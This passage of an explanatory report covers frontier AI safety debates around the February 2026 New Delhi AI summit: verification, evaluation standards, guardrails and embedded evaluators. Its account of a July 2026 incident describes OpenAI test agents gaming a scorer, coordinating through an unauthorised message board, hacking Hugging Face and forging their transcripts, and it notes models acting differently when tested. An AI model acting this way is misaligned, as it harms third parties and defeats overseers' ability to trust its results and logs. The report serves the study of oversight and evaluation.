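# Frontier AI safety on the sidelines of the February 2026 New Delhi summit

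## The summit week and who discussed frontier safety

The Indian government hosted the India AI Impact Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI), in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023, and the first in a developing country. Heads of government and technology executives gave speeches, a very large exhibition ran alongside, and governments endorsed a declaration that came out on 21 February. Much of the week's talk about severe risks from the most capable AI systems took place in meetings that a young organisation, AI Safety Connect, convened at a hotel elsewhere in the city.

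### The summit and its themes

The crowd was bigger than the organisers had planned for. *India kicks off AI Impact Summit amid rising safety concerns* (Hubenko and Kapoor, 2026) reported an expected attendance of about 250,000, along with long queues and overcrowding on the opening day. At the closing press conference, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister of electronics and information technology, said there had been more than 500,000 visitors, according to News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026). NeGD, a government agency, gave a figure of about 600,000 in *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), but it counted the summit as running to 21 February, which may explain part of the difference. The foreign ministry counted 20 world leaders, 45 ministerial-level delegations and a hundred countries, according to New Kerala's *India AI Summit 2026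 Hailed as Grand Success, Showcases Global Leadership* (2026). The government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reported over 500 sessions.

Most of those visitors came for the exhibition. Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit begins* described an all-purpose trade show, with halls full of diagnostic tools, farming platforms and language models for India's many languages. That fitted the host's aim of spreading the use of AI and its benefits to countries that have had little of either.

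The organisers arranged the programme around three principles, which they called sutras: people, planet and progress. The sutras covered seven working themes, called chakras, each with its own international working group. The government explainer *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (Press Information Bureau, 2026) lists them as human capital; inclusion for social empowerment; safe and trusted AI; science; resilience, innovation and efficiency; democratising AI resources; and AI for economic development and social good.

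Safety was one of the summit's seven official themes, and India gave it a fairly specific meaning. The explainer's one-line description of "Safe and Trusted AI" mentions transparency, accountability and "shared safeguards for innovation". The Indian work listed under that heading includes 13 projects on matters such as bias and accountability, a new IndiaAI Safety Institute, and a set of national governance guidelines. Neither the description nor the list mentions deliberate misuse of very capable systems or loss of control over them, though a safety institute could take up both.

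Each of the earlier summits had a different emphasis:

- At Bletchley Park, England, in 2023, more than 150 officials, executives and academics met for an "AI Safety Summit", at which over two dozen countries warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", as the Atlantic Council (2025) recalled.
- In Seoul in 2024 governments widened the agenda to inclusion and innovation, while leading AI companies signed a set of safety commitments.
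- The "AI Action Summit" in Paris in 2025 ended with the United States and Britain refusing to sign the joint declaration.

The summits dropped the word "safety" from their title after the first meeting. "The word safety keeps missing from the title," Cyrus Hodes of AI Safety Connect complained in Delhi, and he feared that it was going missing from the agenda too, according to Lokmat Times' *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026). The think tank IAPS reached a similar judgement in its *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), which described a "continued official shift from frontier AI topics", even as company heads on the summit's stages predicted human-level AI within a few years.

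### Six terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and those about to surpass them. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by an international group of experts, has much the same definition. The term covers the newest model behind a leading company's chatbot, but not an email spam filter. A system at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next.

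People who work on frontier safety mostly worry about two routes to severe harm. *Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, such as faking a letter from a victim's bank, attacking a power grid or getting help with a biological weapon. *Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. It can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, an assistant program told to tidy an inbox might start deleting current mail and carry on after its owner orders it to stop. The owner could still switch the computer off, but that might not work with a much more capable system running on many machines at once.

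The expert report's glossary defines a "loss of control scenario" more strictly, as one in which systems operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". No such scenario has occurred, but there have been smaller episodes. In July 2026, five months after the summit, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts. The UN Security Council held a meeting on frontier AI in September. There Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, named misuse and loss of control as the two major risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on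 frontier AI* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio added concentration of power as a third.

The remaining terms refer to remedies. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Similarly, a driving test checks whether the learner can park and whether they tend to speed when the road is clear.

*Verification* means checking that a developer or a state has done what it promised, without relying on its word. An inspector tests and seals a petrol pump, for example, so that motorists do not have to trust the filling station. Verification differs from evaluation, although the two words appear together so often in Delhi that they can look interchangeable. A company could run an excellent evaluation and then misreport the result, and only verification would catch that. Verification matters most between countries. The organisers of *Verifying International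 AI Agreements*, a gathering in New York in September 2025, wrote in their invitation that such agreements work only if each party can trust that the others are complying.

*Guardrails* are technical measures that stop a deployed AI system from producing harmful output or taking harmful actions. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a poison from cleaning products has a guardrail. Speakers also use the word loosely for rules of any kind, including laws. The trade magazine Voice&Data (2026) reported an argument from the summit week that guardrails and growth are compatible, with India's regulation of synthetic content as the example.

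### AI Safety Connect

Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, who had earlier co-founded the AI policy nonprofit The Future Society, started AI Safety Connect (AISC) in early 2025. Hodes's author note on Just Security describes AISC as a "Track 1.5 diplomacy organisation". Track 1 diplomacy is talks between governments, Track 2 is talks between private experts, and Track 1.5 brings the two groups together. AISC can convene such talks but has no power to bind the participants.

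AI Safety Connect (AISC) schedules its meetings around the diplomatic calendar. The first took place around the Paris summit in February 2025 and the second during the UN General Assembly that September, as Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* reported. New Delhi was the third. Miailhe told an audience there that yearly summits are too slow for the subject, so AISC meets every six months, at each AI summit and at the General Assembly in between. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), Miailhe also listed training for officials and trust-building exercises, some of them behind closed doors. The meetings have grown. AISC announced roughly 100 participants before the UN event, in a press release published as Electronics Media's *AI Safety Connect advances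 the discussion around AI risks* (2025), and the figure for its main day in Delhi was about 250.

AISC's co-host in Delhi was the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a nonprofit society of researchers and professionals. Its director, Berkeley computer science professor Stuart Russell, told the same audience that it had several thousand members and close to 200 affiliated organisations. A local partner, the Digital Empowerment Foundation, helped with the ministers' panel.

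AI Safety Connect's event page lists four funders for the main day: the Minderoo Foundation, Sympatico Ventures, the Future of Life Institute and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF). The first three also provided speakers. Andrew Forrest, who founded Minderoo, gave an opening address at the conference. Eileen Donahoe, the founder of Sympatico Ventures and a former US envoy for digital freedom, spoke there and moderated the ministers' panel two days later. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, appeared at both events. Miailhe is also chief executive of PRISM Eval, an AI evaluation start-up in Paris, according to his profile on the funding platform Manifund.

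None of this is hidden, and in a small field the people who fund safety work are often those who know most about it. But it matters for interpreting the week, because when several speakers at AISC's events agreed that frontier risk was urgent, or that the world needed more testing, some of that agreement predated the events.

### The calendar, inside and outside the summit

The events below are the week's most relevant to frontier safety. "Inside" means that a session was part of the summit's own programme, even if an outside group ran it.

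| Date | Event | Venue | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 17 February | Panel on data, exclusion and ethical AI, with AISC as a partner | Bharat Mandapam | Inside |
| Tuesday 17 February | AISC's closed-door briefing | Not reported | Unclear |
| Wednesday 18 February | AI Safety Connect Day, the full-day conference, including a workshop on unacceptable AI risks and a demonstration fair of safety tools | Imperial Hotel | Outside |
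| Thursday 19 February | Announcement of voluntary company commitments | Main summit | Inside |
| Thursday 19 February, evening | Industry meeting of AISC and the advisory firm DGA Group | Imperial Hotel | Outside |
| Friday 20 February, afternoon | Ministers' panel on international safety coordination | Bharat Mandapam, Hall 6 | Inside |

The full day of panels took place on Wednesday 18 February, although Miailhe told the ministers' audience on the Friday that it had been "on Tuesday". The news agency ANI reported the conference that Wednesday as the day's event, and a participant's notice in Globethics' *Trust as a Global Imperative* (2026) gives the same day and the same hotel. The hour of the ministers' panel is less certain, because AISC had announced it for 15:30 but Digital Watch lists it at 17:00.

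Labels are a poor guide to which events were held inside the summit venue. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) advertised three "side events" for 18 and 20 February, including one on scientific evidence in AI governance, but all three were at Bharat Mandapam, the summit's main venue. The synopsis of Asianet Newsable's *Industry leaders discuss AI safety responsibility in New Delhi event* (2026) placed the Thursday evening meeting "at" the summit, although it was in a hotel.

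Venue and registration are a better test of whether an event was part of the official summit. AI Safety Connect's *International AI Safety Coordination* warned that visitors needed confirmation from the summit's organisers to enter Bharat Mandapam for the ministers' panel, and the government listed the panel among the day's sessions in Digital India's *Nationwide Momentum in Chip Design as India Prepares Workforce for AI Age* (2026). By contrast, the conference's hosts called it an "invitation-only side event" on the page for the workshop, which had separate registration run by AI Safety Connect (2026). AI Safety Connect's *Shared Responsibility* called the industry evening a "satellite event". The official programme for 18 February, in IndiaAI's *Agenda* (2026), lists a research symposium, an industry session and a dinner, none of them at the Imperial Hotel.

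The location of the Tuesday briefing is less clear, because Voice&Data and a second trade outlet, CIOL (2026), covered it without naming the venue. AISC seems not to have counted the briefing among its main events, since it called the Thursday meeting the second of three. By that count, one of AISC's three events was inside the summit and two were outside.

Current and former officials also spoke at the hotel, outside the summit programme. They included Dick Schoof, the Dutch prime minister; Amitabh Kant, who had been India's chief negotiator for its G20 presidency; and Lucilla Sioli, who directs the European AI Office. Inclusion in the programme did not make a session Indian policy. The ministers' panel had a slot, a 200-seat hall and a government notice, but AISC organised it and an AISC funder moderated it. Its inclusion is evidence that the host was willing to have the subject discussed.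 Evidence that the host or other governments adopted any of what was discussed has to come from the commitments and the declaration.

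## The briefing on verification, evaluation standards and guardrails

AI Safety Connect opened its week on Tuesday 17 February, the summit's second day, with a briefing that is probably better described as invitation-only than closed-door. DQ Channels, a magazine for Indian IT resellers, called it a "media briefing" and quoted the speakers by name. The public account comes from the Indian trade press, and the articles in Voice&Data and CIOL share so many phrases that they are largely the same account.

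### What the speakers argued

Eugene Yiga, who leads AISC's communications, moderated. The panelists were AISC's founders, Miailhe and Hodes; Renata Dwan of the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank; Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which helped fund AISC's conference the next day; and Stephen Clare, lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published on 3 February.

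The session's main claim was that safety has to become enforceable. AISC argued that voluntary promises are not enough when billions of people use systems whose workings they cannot see. It wanted testing standards, certification schemes, verification technology and rules that work across borders. Miailhe argued that the frontier companies now take in tens of billions of dollars, so they are no longer start-ups but "industrialists", and that earlier industrial revolutions brought standards and inspections. Neither Voice&Data nor CIOL reported that anyone named an enforcer or a penalty.

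Miailhe also presented safety as a business. Strict standards would create jobs and skills that India could export, by DQ Channels' account, and the panel suggested that verification and auditing could become growth industries, with an advantage for countries that start early. (Miailhe runs an evaluation start-up, so this was not a disinterested forecast.)

Dwan and Brakel discussed who holds power in AI. Dwan said 87% of notable AI models come from the United States and China, and the Global South has 7% of the world's data centres. Brakel put the two countries' share of global computing at 90%, and argued that countries that buy AI could achieve a lot by acting together. Hodes wanted AISC's regular meetings to include channels between the United States and China.

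Clare described an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes faster than the public evidence about it, so governments have to choose between acting early on incomplete information and waiting while the risk grows. Clare said some companies had added safeguards because their tests could no longer rule out that new models would help people develop biological weapons.

Sharma's *AI Security and Guardrails Take Focus at AI Safety Connect* draws on a short interview with Miailhe and on remarks from the wider discussion. Those remarks also included the view, not attributed to anyone by name, that a "kill switch" must work across a whole workflow, so that a stop signal reaches every model and tool in the chain.

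### How verification works

No speaker is on record explaining how anyone would verify an AI agreement, but two technical reports from before the summit do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of checks for rules on very large computing projects. Both reports assume that a well-resourced state may try to cheat.

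Verification requires a promise precise enough to check. "We will develop AI responsibly" is too vague. A promise not to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without giving notice first is better, because people can estimate how many operations, or single arithmetical steps by a chip, a project used. Baker and colleagues give the example of a promise not to release a frontier model widely until its developer has tested how much it would help someone get weapons of mass destruction. They also warn that checking a rule is a separate problem from choosing a good one. A state could stay below 10²⁶ operations and still train a dangerous model.

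The inspectors then have to confirm that a state's declared projects are what it says they are. They also have to rule out undeclared projects, which could run in a hidden data centre or during spare hours at a known one.

How hard it is to rule out a secret project depends on its size. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At an assumed 40% utilisation, a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Reaching the limit of 10²⁶ operations in that time would take about 32,000 chips.

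A project of that size needs many expensive chips from a narrow supply chain, a place to house them, and about as much electricity as a town. A training run a hundred times smaller needs about 320 chips, which would fit in an ordinary server room, and inspectors would be unlikely to find it. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for months, which also exempts smaller users.

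The same arithmetic shows some weak points. If the cheating state takes a year instead of 90 days, it needs only about 8,000 chips. It could also spread the 90-day run over seven fairly unremarkable sites of 5,000 chips each. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training, in which distant data centres share one run, to make this a serious problem. Better algorithms also let developers get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a fixed limit becomes less useful over time.

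The simplest evidence is a count of chips. Inspectors could count the chips in data centres and leave cameras to check that none are moved. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in. New chips might instead report their own location by answering timed signals from servers around the world. If a chip's reply takes 10 milliseconds round trip, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 km from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Counts fail if someone smuggles chips out of the supply chain before inspectors see them, and location reports fail if someone extracts the secret key a chip uses to sign its answers.

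Even so, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than hunt for secret buildings, and they note that tracking is easier when few countries hold the chips. If Brakel's 90% figure is right, an agreement between two governments could cover most of the world's computing, and no agreement could cover much of it without them.

Data-centre inspectors can do more than count chips. Training a model on many chips requires moving far more data between them than answering users' questions does. Inspectors could therefore cap the data that flows in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still run a chatbot but could not usefully join a large training run. Power meters would be less intrusive, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone would reveal a training run that the operator was trying to disguise.

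A verifier can audit records of training runs like a company's books. The operator logs what its chips did, and the verifier re-runs a sample of the logged work to see whether the results match, then looks at the hours left over. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. The forbidden run in the example takes about 69 million, so the operator must account for at least 68% of its hours before the remainder is too small to hide one. If the operator's engineers could secretly reach 60% utilisation, the run would take only 46 million chip-hours, and the operator would have to account for 79%. The check therefore depends heavily on a good estimate of the best possible utilisation, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem, along with detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run. The re-runs also need a data centre that both sides trust not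 to leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

None of this shows what a model can do. To learn that, outsiders need access to the model itself and a way to know that the model they test is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model inside a sealed part of the chip that executes only code both sides have approved, and checking that it matches the model in training or deployment. Existing chips may not withstand an attack by a state. Even a perfectly secure chip would not make up for poor tests, because it only guarantees that the results are authentic.

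Three of Baker and colleagues' six layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. These need the least preparation. How well they work depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie. A state can refuse to cooperate, but Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could then presume a violation, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation.

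In 2025, most of the methods ready for use were old ones. Scher and Thiergart thought the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research, although physical access could often substitute for missing technology. Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around checks built into chips or attached to them until research had made substantial progress. The Delhi panel called verification technology a possible growth industry, but it was talking largely about products nobody had built yet. Baker and colleagues also warned that careless verification could leak secrets or concentrate information and power in the hands of the verifiers.

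### Evaluation standards

Verification can establish that a test took place and that nobody swapped the model. It takes an evaluation standard to say what the test should have been. A standard settles the choices that otherwise lead two honest testers to different answers:

- which version of the model they test, and with what software around it;
- which tasks they set, how many, and in which languages (the companies' commitments two days later took up the last of these);
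- how much time, how many tools and how many attempts the model gets;
- what counts as a failure, and who decides;
- what the testers must publish, and what result should delay a release.

Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said in October 2026 that a better "harness" (the software that turns a model into an agent) could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Testing only the bare model could miss this effect. Solaiman also said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Shared testing tools, which Singapore urged at the ministers' panel later in the summit week, would make comparison easier.

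A standard should also limit what people conclude from a clean result. Suppose a model fails none of 300 independent tests. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the testers can rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but they can't rule out lower ones. In a service that handles a million conversations a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures daily. The highest rate the testers can't rule out is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so they would need about three million tests without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a million.

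The tests need to be independent. If the 300 tests are 30 questions, each worded ten different ways, the result may provide little more evidence than 30 tests would, and the true failure rate could be nearly 10%.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in use as it does under test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Clare co-wrote, questioned this. According to Sharma's summary, reliable testing before release has become harder as systems have grown more capable, and a model may behave safely in a controlled evaluation but differently in the wider world. One possible reason is "evaluation awareness", meaning that the model can detect signs that it is being tested. More tests of the same kind would not solve this problem, because they would still show only how the model behaves under test. The problem makes Clare's "evidence dilemma" worse, because some of the evidence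 that governments are waiting for may be misleading.

### Guardrails and stop controls

Since testing will miss things, developers also put guardrails around the systems they release. Sharma said most of today's guardrails are filters. A filter is a separate program that reads a model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything that matches a forbidden pattern. Developers also train the model itself to refuse certain requests by rewarding it for declining them, which Sharma described as an area of active research. A person or another program can also monitor what a system does over time, notice a series of requests that each look harmless, and suspend the account. Determined people can bypass all of these guardrails, though sometimes only after persistent effort.

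Guardrails also block things they should let through. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of the dangerous ones but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it will block 99 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. A company with paying customers will be tempted to loosen a filter like that.

The panel's point about kill switches applies mainly to agents. Suppose that in a travel-booking assistant, one model plans the trip, a payment tool charges the customer's card, and a script retries any payment that fails. If a payment fails and the customer presses "stop" in the chat window, the planning model halts, but the script keeps trying to charge the card because nobody connected the button to it.

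To prevent this, the builder would have to make every component check for a stop signal before each action. It would also help if each component's permissions expired when the signal went out, so that a component that missed the signal could do little harm. The builder would also need a safe way to abandon half-finished work, or the customer might be charged without getting a ticket. These are mostly engineering decisions. Sharma reported that the speakers in Delhi wanted technical standards to define them, with regulation in the background to encourage companies to adopt the standards.

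### The Hugging Face break-in

Five months later, the behavior of OpenAI's agents provided an unplanned test of these ideas. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on 26 August.

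On 8 July OpenAI started an experiment with ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into software through a known flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves they got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible because the designers had not realised that the flaw offered no way in. Agents given these tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages, and one of them used the store to set up a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually joined and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

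Within hours, agents on the board worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. Their recorded reasoning shows that they held back from simply submitting these flags because they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built such a check, so simply submitting the flags would have worked. The agents instead organised large joint projects to fool the scorer or tamper with it. One project led to the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. About 700 agents took part, and METR concluded that they were mainly after information about how the scorer worked, more than the answer keys.

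The Delhi panel had treated evaluation as a remedy, but the trouble in July started during an evaluation. The statistics used to interpret clean results assume that tests are independent. The 1,200 agents were sharing notes without the testers' knowledge, so their score could not be treated as the result of 1,200 separate tests.

Agents also researched ways to forge or delete their own transcripts, and METR found forged passages in about 7% of the transcripts it assessed. All the forgeries it saw were small. But investigators of such an incident depend on transcripts, and anyone who plans to verify an agreement from logs has to consider that the AI systems, as well as the operators, may tamper with them.

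The panel's argument about stop controls looks stronger after July, but harder to put into practice. About ten hours after the first agent set up the board, a newcomer took over its file of research on cheating and began directing hundreds of others. Switching off the first agent at that point would have achieved little. A stop signal that reaches every part of the official chain may not reach a channel the agents have improvised.

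METR described the limits of its evidence at length. There were over a thousand very long transcripts, too many for the investigators to read in the time they had, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, although METR says the company cut nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited, which is an argument for the enforceable system that the panel wanted.

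### Evaluators inside the companies

Many outside evaluations used to happen shortly before release, on the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wanted "embedded" evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It has an interest in the matter because it hoped to become one, but its point about timing is difficult to dispute.

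Deep access had begun before July, coincidentally in the week of the summit. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot whose assessment window opened on 16 February. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning.

After the break-in, the companies promised evaluators more access. In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. According to EconoTimes, the team has six members, with company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes,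 but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them.

The older terms still applied to a review that METR published five days later. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the entire review but redacted nothing.

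Under the new terms, the investigation was more informative, but the published account of it was less so. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing. They still have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence shows. This is better than taking Anthropic's word, but a rival government would probably not accept it as verification.

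OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they are looking at whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice.
- Transluce, a research nonprofit, is checking the company's own tests, to see how well they pick up behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the length of its stay as six weeks.
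- METR is to study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work.

Critics agreed that this fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes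 it by other means, though it may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

Its main rival, Anthropic, agrees on that last point. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Ten months after the Delhi panel asked for evaluation standards in February, evaluators were working inside two of the leading companies, and each company was still writing its own terms.

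The forecast of a growth industry has held up better. Anthropic and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for evaluating frontier AI. That is a lot of money for a field that had consisted largely of small nonprofits. Miailhe's hope that India would share in the growth has less support so far, since Anthropic and OpenAI have not named any Indian organisation as an evaluator. It is also unsettled who should pay for evaluations. METR did not accept a fee from OpenAI for investigating the break-in, but a billion-dollar industry will need customers, and the obvious ones are the companies being evaluated.

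None of these arrangements is enforceable in the sense the panel meant. Anthropic and OpenAI let the evaluators in voluntarily, after public pledges, and Mowshowitz noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic aims by 15 December 2026 to propose ways for governments to support such evaluators, covering who pays them, what they may see and how they stay independent.

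## The full-day safety conference of 18 February

AI Safety Connect's main day, at the Imperial Hotel on Wednesday 18 February, drew about 250 invited policymakers, researchers and company staff. According to a report by the news agency ANI, which Lokmat Times published unedited, the day had five themes and nine panels, some with staff from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Amazon Web Services. The programme on AI Safety Connect's event page listed high-level discussions in the morning and separate technical and policy tracks in the afternoon. Four smaller sessions ran alongside, including a workshop on unacceptable AI risks.

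Miailhe opened the day by saying that the race to build more capable AI was speeding up and that safety was "clearly not the priority". No speaker is on record as disagreeing. But the speakers had different ideas about what governments should do first, some of which conflict.

### The speeches

Dick Schoof, the Dutch prime minister, spoke in a session on how middle powers can shape AI, titled "Bending the Bell Curve" according to New Kerala's *Netherlands PM Hails India's AI Boom at Global Summit in New Delhi*. Schoof argued that these countries are not "powerless spectators", because the AI supply chain makes all countries depend on one another. A Dutch example is ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips. Schoof added that middle powers make up the largest part of the world economy. The United States and China produce a little over 40% of the world's output, so this is true only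 if nearly every other country counts as a middle power. Middle powers also have far less of the world's computing power, as Brakel had pointed out the day before.

The leverage is also awkward to use, because ASML's machines give the Dutch government influence only if it is willing to withhold them. Its best-known restrictions, on sales to China, followed American pressure. ThePrint's *In Delhi for AI Summit, Dutch PM Schoof calls for global collaboration* (2026) reported that on the Thursday Schoof called for global collaboration on AI without the United States and China, so that other countries could own their AI technologies. That might make them less dependent, but it would do less for frontier safety, since an agreement without those two countries would leave out most of the companies that build frontier AI.

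Schoof was also a caretaker prime minister, so he could promise little. The governing coalition had collapsed in June 2025, according to Arab News' *A new era for Dutch politics*, and Dom (2026) reported in *New Dutch minority government sworn in under centrist Prime Minister Rob Jetten* that Jetten's government took office on 23 February, five days after the speech. The trip had commercial aims too. Netherlands and You's *Prime Minister Dick Schoof Visits AI Impact Summit in India* listed trade, investment and talent alongside a safe and responsible digital future.

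Jetten's government took up the theme after the speaker left office, though there is no sign that the Delhi speech was the reason. In July, three of Jetten's ministers sent parliament a plan for working with other countries on AI, the Government of the Netherlands' *International strategy for safe and responsible AI transition* (2026). A special envoy who is now helping to carry it out told the government's website that no country can shape the future of AI on its own.

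Eileen Donahoe, one of the day's funders, argued that safety helps innovation, contrary to what some people in Washington and Silicon Valley think, because governments, companies and citizens will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it to be reliable and safe. This is probably right about everyday reliability, because a hospital will drop a system that gets doses wrong. It is less convincing for misuse, where the customer and the victim are often different people. A hospital could be happy with a model that also helps a criminal attack another hospital. Donahoe's other argument, that the most urgent risks cross borders and so the responses must too, applies better to misuse.

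Amitabh Kant, the former head of the Indian government's policy think tank, put access first, saying that AI is "not fit for purpose" if women, farmers and students do not use it. He pointed to India's digital public infrastructure (the shared systems behind services such as payments) as a model, and argued that the country's size and many languages position it well to shape how AI serves the next five billion people moving out of poverty.

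Andrew Forrest, the Australian mining billionaire behind the Minderoo Foundation, called it irresponsible "on a historical scale" to release AI without regulating its dangers. He said that people have to measure those dangers before they can manage them.

Kant and Forrest would disagree about many decisions. For example, a company might have a new model that can give farmers crop advice in Marathi, and a regulator might want six months of safety tests first. Kant would see the delay as a harm because the farmers would lose a planting season, while Forrest would think it a mistake to skip the tests.

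One option is to regulate the developers of frontier AI but not farm apps. That works if the app runs on a small model. It works less well if the app runs on a frontier model that anyone can download, because a criminal can get the same model as cheaply as a developer in Pune and strip out the guardrails.

Kant also said that the first mover never wins the battle for a new technology. "Never" is surely too strong, but to the extent that the claim is true, it supports Forrest's argument, because a country that loses little by coming second can wait for the test results.

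Yoshua Bengio's forecast complicates this. In a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, who would argue for a slowdown at Friday's ministers' panel, Bengio said AI would be able to do most human cognitive tasks "in a matter of years, not decades". If AI does its owners' research for them, which earlier technologies did not, the first mover might keep its lead, and countries would have a stronger reason to hurry just when hurrying is most dangerous.

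Lucilla Sioli of the European AI Office described a position between Kant's and Forrest's. The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. Companies that refuse to sign the code must still obey the law, so it is stronger than an ordinary voluntary pledge. Sioli said 27 companies had signed. That number is not very informative, because only a few companies build frontier AI and one large developer, Meta, had declined to sign in 2025. Sioli also announced a forthcoming paper in the journal *Science* on matching the amount of testing to the size of the risk, and said she hoped different countries' experience could contribute to a common framework.

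### SaferAI's model of cyber risk

None of the speeches that ANI reported estimated the size of any of these risks, but one side session offered a way to do so. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, presented its research there to 67 people, according to AI Safety Connect's *From quantitative risk modeling to safe-by-design AI research*. The work on cyberattacks is in a technical report from two months earlier, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025).

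Frontier companies mostly manage risk with if-then rules: if a model passes some test of dangerous ability, then the company adds certain safeguards. Murray and colleagues object that nobody using such a rule has measured the harm, so nobody can say whether the safeguards are enough. They want to estimate the harm in dollars:

expected loss per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per successful attack

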